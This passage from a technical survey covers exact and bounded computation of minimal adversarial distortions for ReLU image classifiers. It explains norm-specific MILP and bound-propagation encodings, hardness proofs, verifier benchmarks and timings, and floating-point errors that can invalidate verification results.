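| Norm | Minimal distortion | Nearest adversarial point |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 5/6 ≈ 0.833 | (5/6, 5/6) |
| L2 | √5/2 ≈ 1.118 | (1, 0.5) |
| L1 | 5/4 = 1.25 | (1.25, 0) |

The L-infinity solution moves both coordinates equally. The L1 solution changes only x1, because a unit of change in x1 raises the left side by 4, compared with 2 for x2. The L2 solution moves the coordinates in the ratio 2:1, the same as their weights. In the other regions, the nearest adversarial points are at least 1.414 away in the L2 norm and 2 away in the L1 norm.

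One formula gives all three minima. A perturbation of size r can raise a weighted sum w·x by at most r·‖w‖_q, where ‖w‖_q is the dual norm of the weights:

- For L-infinity, the dual norm is L1, the sum of the absolute weights. Here it is 6.
- For L2, the dual norm is L2 itself, the Euclidean length. Here it is √20.
- For L1, the dual norm is L-infinity, the largest absolute weight. Here it is 4.

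To raise 4·x1 + 2·x2 from 0 to 5, the input has to move an Lp distance of at least 5 divided by the Lq norm of the coefficients (4, 2), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The minimum distance is 5/4 in L1, 5/√20 in L2 and 5/6 in L-infinity.

The formula is exact only if the point it gives lies in the same activation region and within the valid input range. For example, if x1 could not exceed 1, the rest of the change in the L1 solution would have to be in x2. The nearest point would then be (1, 0.5), at an L1 distance of 1.5.

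### L-infinity as a box

In a decision query, the L-infinity norm only changes the limits on each pixel:

max(0, x_j − r) ≤ x′_j ≤ min(1, x_j + r).

These limits describe a box, and the query needs no new variables. The minimizing MILP shown earlier adds only the variable r and two inequalities per pixel, or 1,568 inequalities for a 784-pixel MNIST image.

### L1 with one extra variable per pixel

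An L1 query requires the absolute changes |x′_j − x_j| to add up to at most r. Without extra variables, this would take one linear inequality for every combination of signs, or 2^784 of them for an MNIST image. Tjeng and Tedrake (2017), in *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, an early version of the work behind MIPVerify, instead introduce one variable e_j per pixel, with

e_j ≥ x′_j − x_j and e_j ≥ x_j − x′_j.

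The program then minimizes the sum of the e_j, which makes each one equal to the size of its pixel's change. For a decision query, the program drops the objective and requires the sum to be at most r. The true L1 distance never exceeds the sum, so any solution is a valid witness.

The new variables are continuous, so they add no cases for the solver to split. Many are also unnecessary. A pixel that starts at 0 can only rise, so its change is x′_j. This applies to the black background that makes up most of an MNIST image.

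Carlini and colleagues needed an L1 encoding for Reluplex, whose original implementation handled only L-infinity distances. They used the identity

|x| = ReLU(2x) − x.

For x = 3 the right side is 6 − 3, and for x = −3 it is 0 + 3. This let them leave Reluplex's code unchanged, but it added 784 ReLUs to a network of 72. They cite these extra ReLUs as a reason L1 runs usually took longer than L-infinity runs. Reluplex finished 6 of the 90 L1 runs and 38 of the 90 L-infinity runs.

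Most of that burden looks avoidable. Reluplex accepts linear constraints, so it could in principle have used the variables e_j instead of extra ReLUs. The ReLU identity forces exact equality with the absolute value, which matters only if a query sets a lower bound on the distance. A query about a ball needs only an upper bound.

### L2 and quadratic solvers

For the L2 norm, the program minimizes the sum of (x′_j − x_j)², and the square root of the minimum is the distortion. This objective needs no auxiliary variables, but it is quadratic, so the solver must handle mixed-integer quadratic programs. Gurobi does, but the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK accept only linear objectives.

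A decision query requires the sum of squares to be at most r², so the solver must handle a quadratic constraint. Some solvers accept quadratic objectives but not quadratic constraints. With such a solver, one can minimize the distance directly and compare the result with r.

A solver limited to linear constraints cannot represent an L2 ball exactly, because linear constraints produce flat sides and the ball is curved. A linear program also has an optimum at a corner of its feasible set. For L1 and L-infinity, the auxiliary variables create a corner at the solution. The L2 solution in the example, (1, 0.5), is instead the midpoint of a straight piece of the decision boundary that runs from (3/2, −1/2) to (1/2, 3/2).

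A linear solver can still bracket the L2 minimum by replacing the ball with a shape that has flat sides. In two dimensions, the following inequalities describe an octagon whose sides touch the circle of radius t:

|x1| ≤ t, |x2| ≤ t, |x1 + x2| ≤ √2·t, |x1 − x2| ≤ √2·t.

Minimizing t over the adversarial points of the example gives t ≈ 1.036 at about (1.036, 0.429). The octagon contains the circle, so no adversarial point can be closer than 1.036 in the L2 norm. The point found is adversarial and has an L2 distance of 1.121, so the true minimum, 1.118, lies between 1.036 and 1.121. Adding a side to the octagon near this point would narrow this range. In 784 dimensions, fitting the ball closely on all sides would take far too many inequalities, so the solver would have to add them one at a time, near the points its search returns.

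### Bound propagation and the dual norm

Verifiers based on bound propagation do not need a quadratic solver for L2 balls. They replace each unstable ReLU with linear bounds and work backwards through the network until they have a linear lower bound on the margin, a·x′ + b, in terms of the input. Over a ball of radius r around x, the smallest value of this expression is

a·x + b − r·‖a‖_q.

Weng and colleagues prove this closed form for every Lp norm with p ≥ 1 and use it to bound the input of every ReLU and the final margin. The norm affects only the choice of q, so the same code works for L1, L2 and L-infinity with almost the same amount of computation.

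In the example, the weights of h1 are (1, 1) and those of h2 are (1, −1). Both have a dual norm k of 2 for L-infinity, √2 for L2 and 1 for L1. Within radius r, each ReLU's input can therefore rise by k·r. Once h1 can become active, the margin is at least

3 − 3·(k·r − 1) − (k·r + 1) = 5 − 4·k·r.

This proves radii below 5/(4k) safe.

| Norm | Proved safe below | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.625 | 0.833 |
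| L2 | 0.884 | 1.118 |
| L1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The L1 bound is exact because the same point, (r, 0), maximizes both ReLUs, h1 and h2. In L2 and L-infinity, the two ReLUs reach their maxima at different points.

For L1 balls on images, the formula gives a loose bound because it ignores the valid pixel range. At an L1 radius of 5, it changes the most influential pixel by 5, although no pixel can change by more than 1. The result is still a valid lower bound. A tighter calculation would change the most influential pixel up to its limit, then the next, until the changes added up to the radius.

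A complete verifier must also give the right answer after it has fixed the phase of every ReLU. Each fixed phase adds a linear constraint, which the dual-norm formula alone ignores. In the example's region with h1 active and h2 inactive, the margin is 6 − 3·x1 − 3·x2. The formula gives an L2 distance of 6/√18 ≈ 1.414 to the nearest adversarial point, but that point, (1, 1), lies outside the region.

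The verifier can account for the constraint with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the region, x1 − x2 + 1 ≤ 0, so adding β·(x1 − x2 + 1) to the margin cannot raise it, and any lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the margin. With β = 1.5, the formula gives a distance of 7.5/√22.5 ≈ 1.581, which is exactly the distance to the region's nearest adversarial point, (1/2, 3/2). The β in α,β-CROWN stands for these multipliers, which the program improves by gradient steps.

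### Why L2 bounds are often loose

The closed form is exact for a linear function, but errors arise at the ReLUs because standard bound propagation keeps a separate interval for each ReLU's input. Within L2 radius r of the example's starting point, the inputs of h1 and h2 fill a disc of radius √2·r, and the intervals replace this disc with the square around it. The bound of 0.884 comes from a corner of the square that no point within radius r can reach. Minimizing the margin over the disc instead would give the exact value, 1.118.

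The error can grow with layer size. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that the box around an n-dimensional ball has a Euclidean radius √n times the ball's. In 1,024 dimensions, the box's radius is 32 times the ball's.

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) reduces this loss by adding an L2 constraint on a whole layer to the intervals. It derives the bounds from semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization that can describe round sets. It proves that, for a network with one neuron and a ball centred at zero, the new bounds are up to √n times tighter. Its experiments include models with 65,000 neurons.

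The constraint is an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates. Multiplying by a weight matrix usually tilts the ellipsoid, so the program has to enclose the result in a larger, axis-aligned one. According to Chiu and colleagues, this works well for networks trained so that their outputs change slowly with the input, but on other networks the ellipsoids can become too large to help. Their method keeps the tilted shape. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without such training, it raised verified accuracy (the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves safe) by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods. With branch and bound, the improvement was 27% to 63.5%.

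These results are for fixed radii. In a bisection search for the minimum, the hardest queries are at radii just below it, and tighter bounds leave fewer cases to split there too.

### Bounds on one norm from another

A known minimum in one norm limits the minima in the others. For any perturbation d of m pixels,

‖d‖∞ ≤ ‖d‖2 ≤ ‖d‖1,

‖d‖2 ≤ √m·‖d‖∞ and ‖d‖1 ≤ √m·‖d‖2.

The minimal distortions satisfy the same inequalities. For example, the L2-nearest adversarial point is at least as far away in L2 as in L-infinity, so the L-infinity minimum is at most the L2 minimum. The L-infinity-nearest adversarial point has an L2 distance of at most √m times the L-infinity minimum, so the L2 minimum is also at most √m times the L-infinity minimum.

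If the nearest point is known, its distance in the other norm gives an upper bound at least as good as the one with √m. For the example network, the table shows what each minimum and its nearest point imply about the other two minima.

| Known minimum | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity: 0.833 | exact | 0.833 to 1.179 | 0.833 to 1.667 |
| L2: 1.118 | 0.791 to 1 | exact | 1.118 to 1.5 |
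| L1: 1.25 | 0.625 to 1.25 | 0.884 to 1.25 | exact |

These ranges are much wider for images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and √784 is 28, so an exact L-infinity minimum of 0.078 implies only that the L2 minimum lies between 0.078 and 2.2, and the L1 minimum between 0.078 and 61. A radius proved safe in L-infinity is also safe in L2 and L1, but it is usually far too small to be informative in those norms.

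Converting an L2 bound to L-infinity occasionally gives a better bound than computing one directly. Weng and colleagues computed certified lower bounds for two small MNIST networks by solving convex programs. For the two-layer network, the average bound was 0.0319 in L-infinity and 0.9182 in L2. Dividing the L2 bound by 28 gives 0.0328, slightly better than the direct L-infinity bound, provided both averages cover the same images and targets. For the three-layer network, the conversion gives 0.0253, compared with 0.0246 computed directly.

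### Measured distances

The next table shows how the scales differ on these two networks, which have 20 neurons per layer. The figures are averages over 100 test images with random target classes. The lower bound is the best Weng and colleagues obtained by any method, and the exact minima come from Reluplex, which they ran only for L-infinity.

| Network | Norm | Certified lower bound | Exact minimum | Attack distance |
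|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | L-infinity | 0.032 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| 2 layers | L2 | 0.918 | not computed | 1.196 |
| 2 layers | L1 | 4.856 | not computed | 11.476 |
| 3 layers | L-infinity | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| 3 layers | L2 | 0.710 | not computed | 1.226 |
| 3 layers | L1 | 3.574 | not computed | 10.722 |

Distances in different norms can't be compared directly. An L1 distance of 11.5 could come from fully changing eleven or twelve pixels, while an L-infinity distance of 0.081 could come from changing all 784 pixels by 0.081, which gives an L1 distance of about 63.5. Comparisons between networks should therefore use the same norm throughout, and a network can be more robust than another in one norm but less robust in a different one.

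The uncertainty also varies by norm. On the two-layer network, the attack distance is 1.3 times the certified bound in L2 but about 2.4 times in L1, so an exact computation would remove more uncertainty in L1.

### Measured times

Weng and colleagues also timed their lower bounds on larger MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer. Fast-Lin uses the dual-norm formula, while the baseline solves a convex program for each bound. The times are in seconds per image on one processor core.

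| Network | Norm | Fast-Lin (s) | Convex programs (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | L-infinity | 0.156 | 20.8 |
| 2 layers | L2 | 0.128 | 195 |
| 2 layers | L1 | 0.139 | 48.1 |
| 3 layers | L-infinity | 1.12 | 52.7 |
| 3 layers | L2 | 0.906 | 714 |
| 3 layers | L1 | 0.863 | 109 |

Fast-Lin's running times hardly depend on the norm. Compared with L-infinity, the convex programs took about twice as long for L1 and 9 to 14 times as long for L2. These are times for computing lower bounds rather than exact minima, but an exact solver has to solve many similar convex programs.

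Tjeng and Tedrake ran their mixed-integer program to find exact minima for two small MNIST networks, one with hidden layers of 40 and 20 ReLUs and the other with three hidden layers of 24. For each of ten images, they looked for the nearest L1 adversarial example in each of the nine wrong classes. The second network took considerably longer, and its slowest run lasted more than eight hours. This was still well below the median runtime of two to three days that one of Reluplex's developers had given them for a network of the same size and architecture.

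In the slowest runs, the solver spent most of its time proving minimality. In each of the ten slowest, it found an adversarial example within 300 seconds whose distance was within 10% of the minimum. Someone who needs only a good upper bound can therefore stop the solver early.

Tjeng and Tedrake write that performance in L2 and L-infinity was comparable to L1, but they give figures only for L1. In Jordan and colleagues' tests on two small networks, however, GeoCert and an MILP solver both took between 3.7 and 8.5 times as long for L2 as for L-infinity. Two small networks are not enough to establish a general ratio, but an L2 computation will probably take several times as long as the L-infinity version.

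### Norms accepted by complete verifiers

| Verifier | L-infinity | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | Linear objective | Linear objective, one extra variable per pixel | Quadratic objective, needs a quadratic solver |
| Reluplex and Marabou | Limits on the inputs | Extra ReLUs or linear constraints | Not directly |
| α,β-CROWN | Dual norm | Dual norm | Dual norm, often with loose bounds |
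| GeoCert | Linear programs | Linear programs | Quadratic programs |

GeoCert's method works for every convex norm. Jordan and colleagues describe solvers in the Reluplex family as limited to L-infinity. That was true of the original implementation, but Carlini and colleagues extended it to L1.

In every norm, the choice is a MILP for small networks and bisection for larger ones. For L2, the MILP becomes a quadratic program, and bisection should preferably use bounds designed for L2 balls.

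### L0, the number of changed inputs

The L0 "norm" counts how many pixels change and puts no limit on how far each one moves within its valid range. In the example the minimum is 1, since changing x1 alone to 1.25 is enough. L0 balls are not convex, and the search becomes combinatorial. An MNIST image has about 2.4 × 10^12 sets of five pixels. If up to ε pixels may change, the worst case of a linear bound on the margin is still easy to compute by adding up the ε largest contributions that individual pixels can make, but this bound is usually too loose for larger ε. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the problem by requiring a certain number of the changed pixels to come from a chosen set. If the bound cannot prove a case safe, the program either fixes one more changed pixel or replaces the set with smaller, overlapping sets that together cover every possibility.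 Once it has fixed all ε pixels, it passes any remaining case to a MILP solver, so the method is complete if the solver is complete. After excluding images with known adversarial examples, and with a limit of 1,800 seconds, it proved 641 of 740 image-network pairs safe for five changed pixels, compared with 375 for the best earlier verifier. For six pixels it proved 367 of 646. Because the L0 minimum is a whole number, it is exactly six when five changed pixels are proved safe and an adversarial example with six is found.

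## What the computation costs and what drives it

In the worst case, every exact method described so far takes time exponential in the number of ReLUs. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no algorithm can avoid this on every network. On trained networks the running time varies enormously, and the total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of it.

### Why the decision query is NP-complete

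NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is one in NP that is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would mean that every problem in NP has one (P = NP), which most researchers think is false.

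Katz and colleagues proved that verifying general linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi proved the same for deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance of an input (*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, 2023). Their result covers targeted and untargeted attacks, in L-infinity and other norms, for inputs stored in a fixed number of bits. The problem is in NP because running the network once is enough to check a proposed adversarial example, and it is NP-hard because a ReLU network can compute any Boolean formula.

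The standard starting point is 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. The following construction turns a formula into a decision query. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Every input starts at 1/2, and the L-infinity radius is 1/2, so the ball contains every possible assignment. The margin is a sum of two kinds of terms:

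- For each clause, a ReLU that is zero when the clause holds. The clause "a or not b or c" becomes ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c), which simplifies to ReLU(b − a − c). For inputs of 0 and 1, it is 1 if a and c are false and b is true, and 0 otherwise.
- For each variable x, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1). This equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, so it is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

None of these terms can be negative inside the ball. The margin therefore reaches zero only at a point where every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds, so an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The network needs only one ReLU per clause and one per variable, so a fast algorithm for decision queries would also solve 3SAT quickly.

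A SAT answer comes with a witness that anyone can check quickly. Researchers do not expect UNSAT answers to have short proofs in general, because proving the absence of adversarial examples is coNP-complete, as Marro and Lombardi point out.

### Approximating the minimum is also hard

One might hope to get a guaranteed approximation quickly instead. If the true minimum is r0 and an algorithm returns a certified lower bound r, its approximation ratio is r0/r. Weng and colleagues proved the following theorem for the L1 norm:

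If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1))·ln n for every ReLU network with n hidden neurons.

ln is the natural logarithm, and o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. The network has fixed weights, real inputs and a single output F. The starting point has F ≤ 0, and a point is adversarial if F > 0. For 1,000 neurons, ln n is about 6.9, but the theorem is about the limit of large n, so it guarantees nothing for any particular size.

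The proof uses the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of given sets that together contain all of n elements. The network has one input for each of the d sets, and all inputs start at 0. A set counts as selected once its input exceeds 1 − 1/d. For each element, the network checks whether some selected set contains it, and the output is positive only if this holds for every element. If the smallest cover has k sets, the minimal L1 distortion is therefore k·(1 − 1/d). An algorithm that approximated the distortion would approximate the smallest cover equally well, and earlier work showed that this is impossible within the same factor unless P = NP.

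In this proof, n is the number of elements. The network also has units for the sets, and each maximum or minimum takes several ReLUs to compute. If n counted every ReLU instead, the logarithm would remain, but the constant in front of it would be smaller.

The argument depends on using L1, where each selected set adds to the distance. In L-infinity, selecting all the sets gives no larger a distance than selecting one, so the minimal distortion would be 1 − 1/d regardless of the cover.

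Weng and colleagues also give a version under a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which states that, for some δ > 0, no algorithm solves every 3SAT problem with n variables in time proportional to 2^(δn). Under this hypothesis, for some fixed c between 0 and 1, even algorithms that take 2^(o(n^c)) steps cannot achieve the ratio.

### What the theorems leave open

These proofs show that some networks are hard to analyse. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they choose the networks without considering how likely training is to produce them. A proof about typical networks would need assumptions about the data and the training method, and such proofs exist only for very specific cases.

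The theorems also concern guarantees that hold for every network, so a method can still give good bounds on a particular one. Fast-Lin has no guaranteed ratio, but its lower bounds were within a factor of two to three of the exact minima on small MNIST networks.

The worst-case number of cases can be far higher than the number a solver examines. In the encoding tests by Tjeng and colleagues, 121 unstable ReLUs allowed about 2.7 × 10^36 combinations of phases, but the solver examined an average of two nodes per image. Even small networks can take a long time to verify. The aircraft collision avoidance networks have only 300 ReLUs, but Ladner and colleagues note that the original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

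### Unstable ReLUs

The solver splits only on unstable ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues compared five MNIST networks at a fixed L-infinity radius of 0.1. Three had certified training, which minimizes a proved upper bound on the worst-case loss, and two had adversarial training. Classes ruled out are wrong classes that the bounds alone prove the network cannot predict within that radius. All figures except the total number of ReLUs are averages per image.

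| Network | Training | Total ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Classes ruled out | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 |
| Large convolutional | Certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 |
| 2 layers of 200 | Adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| 1 layer of 500 | Certified | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.4 |

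The first two networks have identical architectures, but the second has 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs and took 39 times as long. The slowest network has only 500 ReLUs. Its average time would be higher without the 20-minute limit, which stopped 16% of its runs. Bounds could not rule out any wrong class for this network, so the solver had to consider all nine.

The total number of ReLUs still affects the time needed to compute bounds. On the large convolutional network, at least 95% of the images needed no branching, so most of the 46 seconds probably went into bounding its 48,064 ReLUs.

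A few images also need far more computation than the average. For the network with two layers of 200, the solver needed no branching on the median image, more than 2,000 nodes on each of the hardest 1%, and 103,481 on the worst. An estimate based on a pilot run of ten images can therefore be far too low for a full test set.

The networks in the table differ in more than their number of unstable ReLUs, so the comparison alone does not prove that instability causes the slowdown. Better evidence comes from ReluSplitter, a tool that Li and Nguyen used to create a benchmark for the 2026 verification competition. Ladner and colleagues say it rewrites a network to make stable ReLUs unstable without changing the function the network computes. The minimal distortion therefore stays the same, but the network becomes harder to verify.

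Sparser weights can also reduce computation time. Tjeng and colleagues took the 500-ReLU network, set the smallest 80% of its first-layer weights and 25% of its output weights to zero, and rescaled the rest. The average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the share of images that timed out fell from 16% to 3%. Test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. However, this changes the network, so its minimal distortions are not those of the original.

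Training also affects searches for the minimum. Bosman and colleagues analysed three versions of a small convolutional MNIST network that Mirman and colleagues had trained in 2018. The average verification gap (the width of the bracket) was 0.037 for the version with adversarial training and 0.006 for the version trained with DiffAI, a method that trains on computed bounds.

### How the radius affects stability

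A first-layer ReLU becomes unstable when the ball reaches the boundary where the ReLU's phase changes. In L-infinity, ignoring the limits on pixel values, this happens at radius |z|/‖w‖_1, where z is the ReLU's input at the starting point and ‖w‖_1 is the sum of its absolute weights. This radius is 1/2 for both ReLUs in the example network. In later layers, the computed bounds also loosen as the radius grows, so the verifier may have to treat a ReLU as unstable even if its phase never changes within the ball.

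Tjeng and colleagues counted unstable ReLUs at different radii for three of the networks above, and the number increased with the radius in all three. For the small convolutional network with certified training, which targeted a radius of 0.1, the number rose sharply just beyond 0.102. For this network, 96% of test images had no adversarial example within 0.1, so their minimal distortions are larger than that. Most of these minima probably lie where many more ReLUs are unstable, so the average of 3.5 seconds at radius 0.1 is a poor guide to the time needed to find them.

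The same architecture trained for a radius of 0.4 had only 173 unstable ReLUs at that radius. The number of unstable ReLUs therefore depends more on how far the radius exceeds the one used in training than on its absolute size.

Anyone planning an exact computation can estimate its difficulty with little compute by running an attack, computing bounds within the attack's distance, and counting the unstable ReLUs. The count predicts difficulty better than the network's size does, although for some images a few hundred can already be too many, as in the 500-ReLU network.

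### Why a minimum costs more than a fixed-radius check

The lower bound that branch and bound uses to discard a case equals the true smallest margin minus the relaxation error. When the radius is well below the minimal distortion, the margin is large and a crude relaxation is enough. As the radius approaches the minimal distortion, the margin shrinks to zero, so the error must shrink too, which usually takes more splits.

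In the example network, the smallest margin within radius 0.6 is 0.8. Interval bounds underestimate it by 0.6, giving a lower bound of 0.2, which is positive and so proves the radius safe. Within radius 0.8, the smallest margin is 0.2, but the bounds underestimate it by 1.6. The lower bound is then −1.4, which doesn't prove safety, so the verifier has to split.

When the radius is just above the minimum distortion, adversarial points exist but are hard to find. In the example, they fill 0.3% of the box at radius 0.9 and only 0.02% at radius 0.85. With hundreds of pixels, the share falls much faster as the radius shrinks. Tjeng and colleagues found that a gradient attack is most likely to miss when the minimum is close to the radius. The verifier then has to find an adversarial point itself by searching through cases.

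A search for the minimum distortion has to answer hard queries at radii close to that minimum for every image in a test set, while a check at one fixed radius meets such queries only for the images whose minimum is near that radius. Running queries in parallel reduces the elapsed time, and reusing conflicts saves some work, but neither removes the hard queries.

Published times show how much longer it can take to find a minimum than to check a fixed radius. Tjeng and colleagues checked all 10,000 MNIST test images at a fixed radius in about ten hours on eight processors, or roughly 30 processor seconds per image. Bosman and colleagues used 8,132 processor hours to find 2,301 minima when running two queries at a time, or about 3.5 hours each. The ratio of about 400 is only a rough indication because the networks, training methods and verifiers all differed.

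In that experiment, network size was again a poor predictor of computation time. A network with layers of 50 ReLUs took about two processor hours per image, while one with two layers of 256 took 0.43. The smaller network was also more robust, with an average safe radius of 0.058 on training images compared with 0.037. Its search therefore had to resolve queries at larger radii, which may explain part of the difference in time.

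### The largest networks checked at a fixed radius

In 2017, MNIST networks with fewer than 100 hidden units were difficult for complete verifiers. Tjeng and colleagues soon used MILP to extend fixed-radius checks to a residual CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs. At a radius of 8/255, runs took 15 seconds on average, and only 0.31% of images reached the time limit. Certified training made this possible by leaving 98% of the ReLUs stable, but it also produced a network that misclassified 73% of the unmodified test images.

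The annual verification competition now includes much larger networks. Its 2026 benchmarks, listed by Ladner and colleagues, include residual networks for CIFAR-100 (colour photographs in 100 classes) with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and a limit of 100 seconds per query. The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. Its 18 queries share a six-hour time limit and range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. A network's inclusion in the benchmarks doesn't show that any tool can verify it, since a tool can time out on every query.

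α,β-CROWN won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe Clip-and-Verify, a method added to α,β-CROWN that year. It removes parts of a case already proved safe and uses the rest to tighten the bounds on hidden units. This cut the total running time by more than half on one set of control problems. NeuralSAT came second in 2025 and PyRAT third. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second in 2026.

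Many fixed-radius queries need no search. SuperSimple, a baseline that runs an attack and then an incomplete verifier without splitting cases, ranked ninth of thirteen tools in 2026. That rank overstates its strength, because some of the tools below it are more sophisticated but were run on fewer benchmarks. A tool like this would usually fail to find a minimum, because it cannot settle queries that both its attack and its bounds leave open.

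The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes queries that a basic bound could prove. The remaining queries are more like those in the later steps of a bisection, but their radii are still fixed in advance and may not be near any image's minimum distortion.

### The largest networks with known minima

For exact or nearly exact minima, the networks are much smaller. All the results in this table are for MNIST and the L-infinity norm.

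| Year | Source | Network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Carlini and colleagues | 72 ReLUs | 38 of 90 runs finished |
| 2017 | Tjeng and colleagues | 40 and 60 ReLUs | All runs finished |
| 2021 | Strong and colleagues | Up to 800 ReLUs | Best method solved 61 of 200 |
| 2025 | Bosman and colleagues | Layers of up to 1,024 ReLUs | Unanswered queries widened the bracket in 61 of 2,301 cases |
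| 2026 | Elsaleh and colleagues | Fully connected competition network | 185 of 1,000 images solved |

The precision and time limits differ, so the success rates are not directly comparable.

Tjeng and colleagues also grouped images by minimal distortion, in bins 0.01 wide, for four convolutional networks with 4,804 ReLUs each. They included only images with an adversarial example within the radius used in training, where certified training keeps most ReLUs stable.

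### CIFAR-10 and traffic signs

Bosman and colleagues also tried to find minimal distortions for CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic signs. They selected 100 test images from each dataset, kept those the network classified correctly, and ran bisection with α,β-CROWN on GPUs, with a one-hour limit per query. The table compares conventional training with adversarial training on images attacked with a single gradient step at a radius of 8/255. Unsolved images are those for which every query failed. The average gap is taken over the remaining images, and the smallest possible gap is one pixel level, or 0.004.

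| Network | Training | Images unsolved | Images with an unanswered query in the bracket | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Conventional | 30% | 44% | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | Adversarial | 51% | 31% | 0.017 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Conventional | 22% | 39% | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Adversarial | 54% | 44% | 0.024 |
| GTSRB, layers of 256 | Conventional | 0% | 25% | 0.005 |
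| GTSRB, layers of 256 | Adversarial | 0% | 66% | 0.019 |
| GTSRB, layers of 1,024 | Conventional | 0% | 63% | 0.010 |
| GTSRB, layers of 1,024 | Adversarial | 0% | 76% | 0.028 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | Conventional | 0% | 85% | 0.016 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | Adversarial | 0% | 90% | 0.029 |

Only the conventionally trained traffic-sign network with layers of 256 came close to the grid's precision. For some images on the convolutional traffic-sign networks, the verifier could not prove that any radius above zero was safe. Bosman and colleagues concluded that complete verification required too much computation to produce reliable distributions of minima for either dataset.

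The GPUs were older consumer cards with 11 GB of memory each, and α,β-CROWN has improved since, so repeating the experiment today would probably leave smaller gaps. The gaps would have to be much smaller for the results to be useful for judging adversarial training. On the two larger traffic-sign networks, the average gap after adversarial training was 0.028 or 0.029, almost as large as the 8/255 (0.031) perturbation that the training was meant to resist.

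## How a reported minimum can be wrong and how to check it

Reporting a minimal adversarial distortion means claiming that an adversarial example exists at distance U and that none exists within a slightly smaller distance L. Anyone can check the upper bound by running the example through the network. The lower bound comes from an UNSAT answer or a MILP solver's bound, and neither provides an example to inspect. Accepting it requires trusting the verifier's code, its arithmetic and the user's formulation of the problem.

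### Checking the witness

The check should test the witness, the adversarial example returned by the solver, in the software that will run the network in practice, including any preprocessing. The network must classify the witness differently from the original input, and every pixel of the witness must lie in the valid range. The check should also measure the witness's distance from the stored input, because the radius a solver prints may differ slightly from the actual distance.

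The 2026 verifier competition followed similar rules. Ladner and colleagues ran each counterexample's input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing neural networks, and ignored the tool's reported outputs. The input had to satisfy the specification exactly. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a radius safe while another got credit for a counterexample just outside it. A tolerance of 0.0001 remained for the network's outputs. A counterexample that needed this tolerance earned full points but could not overturn another tool's UNSAT answer.

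A correct witness can fail the check because of rounding. The example network's nearest adversarial point is (5/6, 5/6), but single precision (32 bits) cannot represent 5/6 exactly, and the nearest number is about 2 × 10^-8 too small. With both coordinates rounded to that number, the margin is about +1.2 × 10^-7, so the network keeps the original class. With both at the next larger single-precision number, the margin is −2.4 × 10^-7 and the class changes. The remedy is to move the witness slightly past the decision boundary and report its new distance as U.

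### Rounding and the lower bound

Most verifiers treat the network as a function of real numbers, but a deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation. If the true margin at some point is positive but smaller than the accumulated rounding error, the computed margin can be negative. The deployed network's predicted class then changes inside a radius the verifier has proved safe. The verifier also rounds in its own calculations, which can make its proof invalid even for the real-valued network.

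Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can make complete verifiers give false assurances of robustness. They adjusted the brightness of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images until MIPVerify could only just prove them robust at a fixed radius. They then searched within that radius for images that the network misclassified when run in PyTorch. They tested 64 images with five ways of computing convolutions and found such a counterexample in 82 of the 320 combinations. The fastest and least accurate convolution method produced 32 of the 82. The true minimum of a deployed network can therefore depend on the software and hardware that run it.

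Jia and Rinard chose these images to be as hard as possible for the verifier. A search for the minimum creates the same difficulty because it adjusts the radius until a proof only just succeeds. This matters more as the radius gets closer to the minimum. In the example network, the smallest margin at a radius 0.001 below the minimum is 0.006, about 50,000 times the single-precision error in the witness above. At a radius 10^-8 below the minimum, the margin is smaller than that error.

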